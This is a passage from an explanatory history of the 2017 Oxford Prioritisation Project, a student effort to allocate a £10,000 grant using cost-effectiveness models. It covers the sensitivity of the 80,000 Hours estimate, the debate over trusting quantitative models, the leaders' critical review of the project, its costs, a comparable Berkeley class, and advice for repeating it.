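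Counting far-future effects might also change the bottom of the ranking. With Dickens's inputs, the far-future effects of GiveDirectly's cash transfers were worth about a thousand times their direct effects. The Project counted far-future effects for MIRI but not for StrongMinds.

### The range for 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours benefited from the narrow range of its estimate, which a reader had criticised and the organisation itself agreed was too small. A wider range would have reduced the weight on the estimate, and MIRI was not chosen because its own estimate had lost weight in this way.

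The imaginary charity A shows how large this effect can be. If its median stays at 1,000 but its spread doubles to 1, its posterior mean falls from 427 to 119, or by a factor of about 3.6. If the spread triples, the mean falls to 52, or by a factor of eight. 80,000 Hours led MIRI by a factor of a little under six, so it would have stayed ahead after a moderate correction but might not have after a large one.

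A team member replied that 80,000 Hours would probably still have won. Some of the careers it influenced led to donations for global health, which are a fairly safe way of doing good, and the update favours safe bets. MIRI worked only on a problem with high risk and high potential return. The team member called this argument "handwaving" and accepted that the team should have modelled it. The argument still has some force, because if half of the value came from ordinary pledges that the model had valued correctly, that half would be worth about 500 HEWALYs, nearly three times MIRI's figure, even if the more ambitious careers achieved nothing.

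The price of a pledge was also doubtful. Giving What We Can's later figures suggest cutting the raw estimate for 80,000 Hours to about a quarter. Under the lognormal formula, the posterior would fall proportionally less because it also depends on the prior, so 80,000 Hours would keep at least 260 HEWALYs and still beat MIRI's 180.8. 80,000 Hours would stay first after either a modest cut to its estimate or a modest increase in its uncertainty, but probably not after both.

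### Whether to believe the numbers

The team used these figures to pick the winner, but the member who had built the MIRI model did not think the grant should have rested on them. This member found GiveDirectly a reasonable basis for the prior's median but knew of no principled way to choose its variance, and some of the models' inputs were very speculative. They wrote that the results could serve as rules of thumb but should certainly not be taken literally. They would rather have spent the time gathering qualitative information, such as evidence about MIRI's work that nobody yet knew how to put into a formula.

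The commenter who had asked for a sensitivity analysis made the opposing case. He was unsure whether models lead to better choices than careful qualitative judgement, and wondered how anyone could find out. But so few people used serious models to make decisions that he wanted to see more of them, even if qualitative judgement eventually turned out to be better. He advised identifying what a model leaves out, judging which way the omissions would push the answer, and adjusting the decision accordingly.

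These positions are closer than they look, because both allow a model to inform a decision without determining it. GiveWell later settled on much the same practice. In *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, it planned to keep its best-guess models and spend more time on perspectives from outside them, instead of building more elaborate models. One of its concerns was the optimizer's curse, the tendency for the highest of several uncertain estimates to be too high. The Project's update was a formal way to correct for this, but it was only as reliable as its prior, which was the part the team could justify least.

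Another suggestion was to choose the prior by checking which one would have best predicted the impact of charities in earlier years. This could work for therapy or bed nets, where researchers can measure results within a few years, but it could help little in estimating the impact of MIRI, whose value depended on a catastrophe that might happen decades later.

In 2026 Rethink Priorities launched a Cross-Cause Fund, which also uses explicit models to compare work on global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks. It divides donations among several funds instead of giving everything to the winner, using 14 worldviews that differ on matters such as risk and the weight of the far future. Some of these worldviews give the far future no weight, so an enormous estimate like MIRI's cannot determine the whole allocation. Rethink Priorities also spreads the money because each fund achieves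 less with every additional dollar, which matters for the $200 million budget assumed in its recommended split but would hardly have mattered for the Project's £10,000.

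## October 2017: the leaders' review and the replies to it

On 12 October 2017, five months after the grant, Lagerros and Sittler published their review of the Project. They judged it against the six goals Sittler had written in January, and found that it had failed, or probably failed, at three and succeeded only in a limited sense at the other three. They relied mostly on their own impressions and conversations with members, plus the survey that three people answered.

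### Verdicts on the goals

The team had published its reasoning in 38 posts, which included members' statements of their views, transcripts of discussions, small contributions to probability theory and the four models. The leaders thought the models moderately useful and most of the earlier work much less so. They received fewer comments on the Effective Altruism Forum than they had expected and believed that few people had read the models, although MIRI mentioned them in its newsletter.

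Readers of the review suggested reasons for the silence. One thought the work was too detailed for ordinary students but too shallow for professional researchers at places such as GiveWell, whose work it partly repeated. Another said a useful comment could take a whole evening, for little reward, because it meant reading the post and probably some earlier ones, thinking hard, perhaps doing some research, and writing a careful reply. This reader had found the first posts unexciting, had mostly stopped reading until the models appeared, and would have preferred fewer, better posts. The early posts may therefore have reduced the audience for the models.

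The leaders did not think the Project had led anyone to consider a career in prioritisation research who would not have considered it anyway, with one possible exception. Sittler guessed that this member had a 15% chance of entering the field and that, if they did, there was a 30% chance that the Project had caused it. Together, these guesses imply a 4.5% chance that the Project would cause the member to enter the field.

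A forty-year career is about 80,000 hours, so this 4.5% benefit amounts to 3,600 hours, more than four times what the two leaders put into the Project. But the member would presumably have done something else useful with those years, so the gain is only the difference in value between the two careers. Both percentages are also guesses about one person.

The Project did no better at training people who earn to give. At the start, the leaders thought about three members might take that path, but by the end they gave only one member more than a 50% chance. In any case, they doubted that members had become much better at choosing charities.

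The leaders had also hoped that members would discuss their work with the rest of Oxford's student group and that others would start similar research. The group was largely indifferent, as the small turnout at the announcement suggested. The leaders thought they could have done more to bring the two groups together, but only by giving up something else. A reader whose application to the team had failed suggested that rejections were another cause, since the people in Oxford most interested in the Project had probably applied, and many of those turned down would have wanted nothing more to do with it.

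Sittler and Lagerros thought the Project had achieved its goal of giving local groups something to do, since other groups could copy the format, but they weren't sure that copying it would be worthwhile. They thought it had arguably achieved its sixth goal, finding out whether such a project can work, because so much had turned out differently from what they expected. They guessed that 25% to 75% of the Project's value came from what the two of them had learned about their own strengths and weaknesses and about how groups work.

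### The costs, and whether the Project was worth them

Sittler tracked about 150 hours of his work on the Project, but estimated that he had done about 500 hours of focused work and at least 200 hours of less focused work. Lagerros estimated that he had spent 100 hours. The advisers spent about 20 hours in total, and expenses were about £500.

A reader on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, thought it somewhat crazy to spend 800 hours allocating £10,000. The reader first claimed that the leaders could have earned more than the grant in a minimum-wage job, then corrected this to about £6,000, at £7.50 an hour. The reader still thought the leaders were well able to earn £12.50 an hour, which would have made them £10,000 and let them give twice as much to almost any reasonably effective charity.

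A member of the team agreed that the grant was too small for the effort, and added that 800 hours was an underestimate because it covered only the two leaders. But the member did not accept that almost any charity would do, since charities differ so much in cost-effectiveness. The Project's final figures support this objection. They imply that a random choice among the four shortlisted organisations would have been worth about a third as much as giving to the winner, 80,000 Hours, so £20,000 given at random would have done less good than £10,000 given to 80,000 Hours. This comparison depends on trusting the figures, however, and CEA would realistically have spent the money on something it considered useful rather than choosing at random.

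Another answer was that the Project's main aims were training and building a community, and that the donation was secondary. Sittler's list of goals supports this. But this answer defends the plan better than the result, since the leaders found that little of the training had worked.

Sittler guessed, with low confidence, that running the Project had been slightly worse than not running it. He thought that without it he would have been happier and less stressed for more than six months, had more time for his studies, and probably written about prioritisation on his own. He intended to give a lot of weight to doing good when choosing a career, so harm to his studies or wellbeing could also affect other people. He was a little more confident that the Project had been bad by his own values, which gave more weight to himself and his friends, and said he would probably decline to go through it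 again. He also thought it would have been better to build models informally with two or three close friends, but he had not known enough to see this beforehand.

This fits with the high value the leaders placed on their own learning, because that value was a share of the benefits before costs, and Sittler bore most of the costs. He could still imagine the Project proving worthwhile if what he had learned improved a major career decision, if the member with the 15% chance went into the field, or if another group copied the idea and did far better.

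Some readers thought he was being too harsh. One argued that leading a real team to a deadline teaches things that many people learn only much later, if at all, so his time had probably been well spent. Another pointed out that a bad outcome does not show the decision was bad. An attempt with a one-in-ten chance of returning thirty times what was put into it will usually fail, but it is still worth making.

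The leaders had already drawn this distinction in places. They called admitting so many beginners a mistake because they had misread evidence available at the time. They thought their application questions were a poor choice in hindsight, but might still have been the right one given what they knew. Sittler judged the whole Project by how it turned out, which leaves open whether he was right to start it.

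### What went wrong

The leaders traced much of the trouble to how they had read the applications. They knew the subject well, so when an applicant hinted at an idea, they recognised the full argument and gave the applicant credit for it. They wanted a knowledgeable team, which may have led them to overlook signs that they were not getting one. They also read polished answers as if they were casual conversation. The waterslide question was too easy to separate the best applicants, and the research question was too vague.

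Uneven knowledge would have mattered less if the training had worked. Its failure made the leaders more pessimistic about producing researchers through organised programmes, and more confident that the work requires a very rare mindset that is hard to teach. These are broad conclusions to draw from a few weeks of presentations and reading with a handful of people. Lagerros added that several members might well have learned new concepts and practised critical thinking, but not in a way that helped much with prioritisation.

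Sittler and Lagerros had also assumed that unmotivated members would leave. This would have done little harm, because the leaders would no longer have had to manage them, so a large team seemed a sensible precaution. Some did leave, but others disliked dropping out even more than they disliked the work, and did just enough to stay.

The leaders kept their original goals for too long. They tried many ways of reaching them, but changing the goals would have been embarrassing because they had described them publicly and to funders.

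Before the Project, the leaders had worried that members would defend whichever charity they already favoured. This was hardly a problem, mostly because members avoided the argument. Each preferred to keep researching the area they knew and cared about. The leaders suspected that members had different minimum standards. Someone who starts from bed nets looks only for things better than bed nets, while someone who starts from AI safety may find nothing in global health worth considering. They cannot both be right about the minimum, but members were extremely reluctant to settle such disagreements. Members also deferred too much to authority, including to Sittler's latest ranking.

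One reader thought this confirmed the original worry, since members had given up their favourite charities but not their favourite causes. Another feared that the whole movement was splitting in the same way, into groups that no longer understood one another's arguments. This reader suggested asking people who do not support a cause to help evaluate work within it, because its supporters usually do the evaluating and tend to be too optimistic.

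The leaders also became much less confident that a large donation makes a group's discussions more truthful. The money did help in one way, because with a decision coming, anyone could end an unproductive discussion without seeming rude. But members still talked about whatever they liked or knew many facts about. One of them described always feeling safe, because the money would almost certainly go somewhere good whatever they did.

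Members also lacked some of the necessary skill. When the leaders asked what would change their minds, nearly everyone, often including the leaders, gave answers that would not have done so in practice. Some named general evidence on the topic. Others named decisive evidence that they never expected anyone to find. For example, a supporter of AI safety research might promise to reconsider if someone proved that advanced AI was impossible.

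### A similar experience in Berkeley

Students at the University of California, Berkeley, had already tried giving beginners money and letting them choose how to use it. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Effective Altruists of Berkeley, June 19, 2015* (2015) describes a class that two students, Ajeya Cotra and Oliver Habryka, taught to 18 others with a $10,000 grant. About 30% of the money went to weekly exercises in which each student had $20 to give to a charity. The rest was for a final project, in which small groups competed to find a creative way to multiply the money's impact.

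The students took several weeks to come up with ideas, and many could think of nothing better than giving the money to the Against Malaria Foundation. The winning group planned events where students would take the Giving What We Can pledge. In reply to the Oxford review, someone from the Berkeley group recalled that students had proposed projects because it was required to pass, that nobody had carried them out, and that the money had paid for the group's later costs. The Oxford leaders had expected an unrestricted choice to motivate people, but in both places it seems to have left many unsure where to begin.

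The Berkeley class gives more support to the idea that money helps, since Open Philanthropy reported that students seemed more invested when more money was at stake. But the liveliest debate came when the whole class had to agree on one of two charities, so the need to persuade others may have mattered as much as the amount. The organisers considered offering less money for the final project the next time.

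In 2016 the class had more visible results. Shah, Cotra and colleagues report in *EA Berkeley Spring 2016 Retrospective* that at least 7 of the 16 students took the pledge and two became vegetarian. The Oxford leaders considered the class far less ambitious than their Project, and the person from Berkeley agreed, doubting that it had made any student more likely to go into prioritisation research. But Shah and colleagues report that Giving What We Can valued the group's nine or more pledges that term, inside and outside the class, at $540,000, or about $60,000 each. At that rate the seven from the class would be worth $420,000. Giving What We Can's later estimates were much lower, but even a quarter of that sum would be several times the Oxford grant. Persuading beginners to act on existing research may have done more good than trying to turn them into researchers.

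### Advice for another attempt

Habryka thought that the choice of students mattered most to the class's success, and the Oxford leaders came to a similar view. They advised anyone repeating the Project to start with a small team whose members were all experienced and fully committed. One way to find them would be to try out a large group and keep the best few, though the leaders worried that this would create an unpleasant atmosphere. Another would be to have applicants build a model, receive feedback and submit a second version, which would test them on the work they would be doing.

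They urged future teams to build models, however simple, from the first day. Even the less experienced members had made much more progress once they were modelling particular organisations. This makes sense, because a beginner can find out what a course of therapy costs without knowing which of the world's problems is most important.

A team that starts modelling early needs organisations to model, so the leaders suggested a fixed shortlist from different areas. They said a team could instead search one small area, such as mental health or biosecurity, but advised against searching every area at once, as the Project had tried to do. They mildly preferred the shortlist because they had already used one with some success. One reader replied that the original task was indeed too hard, and would have trained people on many small, concrete comparisons before attempting anything so abstract.

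Another reader, who had hoped for something more radical than a grant to 80,000 Hours, would instead have excluded charities the movement already favoured. The team would then have had to do new research, and members could have questioned the accepted view without the risk of looking stupid. But the models relied heavily on work others had already done, such as 80,000 Hours' scoring of its own results. The team had dropped even the Good Food Institute as too hard to model, and there would often be less information about a little-known charity.

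The leaders also recommended a much shorter project, either a month with regular meetings or a week of full-time work. The team had built the models and settled their inputs in about that much time. A closer deadline might motivate people, and less would be lost if the project failed. A reader liked the idea of a week away because people could set aside one block of time and would not have to keep reminding themselves where they had left off.

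The leaders thought a grant of £1,000 to £2,000 might have brought nearly all the same benefits, but acknowledged that people they respected disagreed. Those closest to the Project tended to think the amount mattered little, while outsiders tended to want more. One reader had considered getting involved but decided against it, partly because the Project came across as a learning exercise for students. This reader thought £10,000 was too small to bother with and would have taken only a much larger sum seriously. The leaders concluded that £10,000 could still be worth asking for, since the real cost to the funder was low, but that a team should be open about how little the amount mattered and consider going ahead with less.

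In 2021 a manager of the EA Infrastructure Fund, which pays for projects that support the movement, suggested trying the format again to train grantmakers. The manager was wary of letting one person decide alone, having seen discussion and voting among several grantmakers prevent harmful grants. They wrote that overseeing a team like the one in Oxford would take some work, but that if someone applied to run one, they would be "quite interested in funding it".
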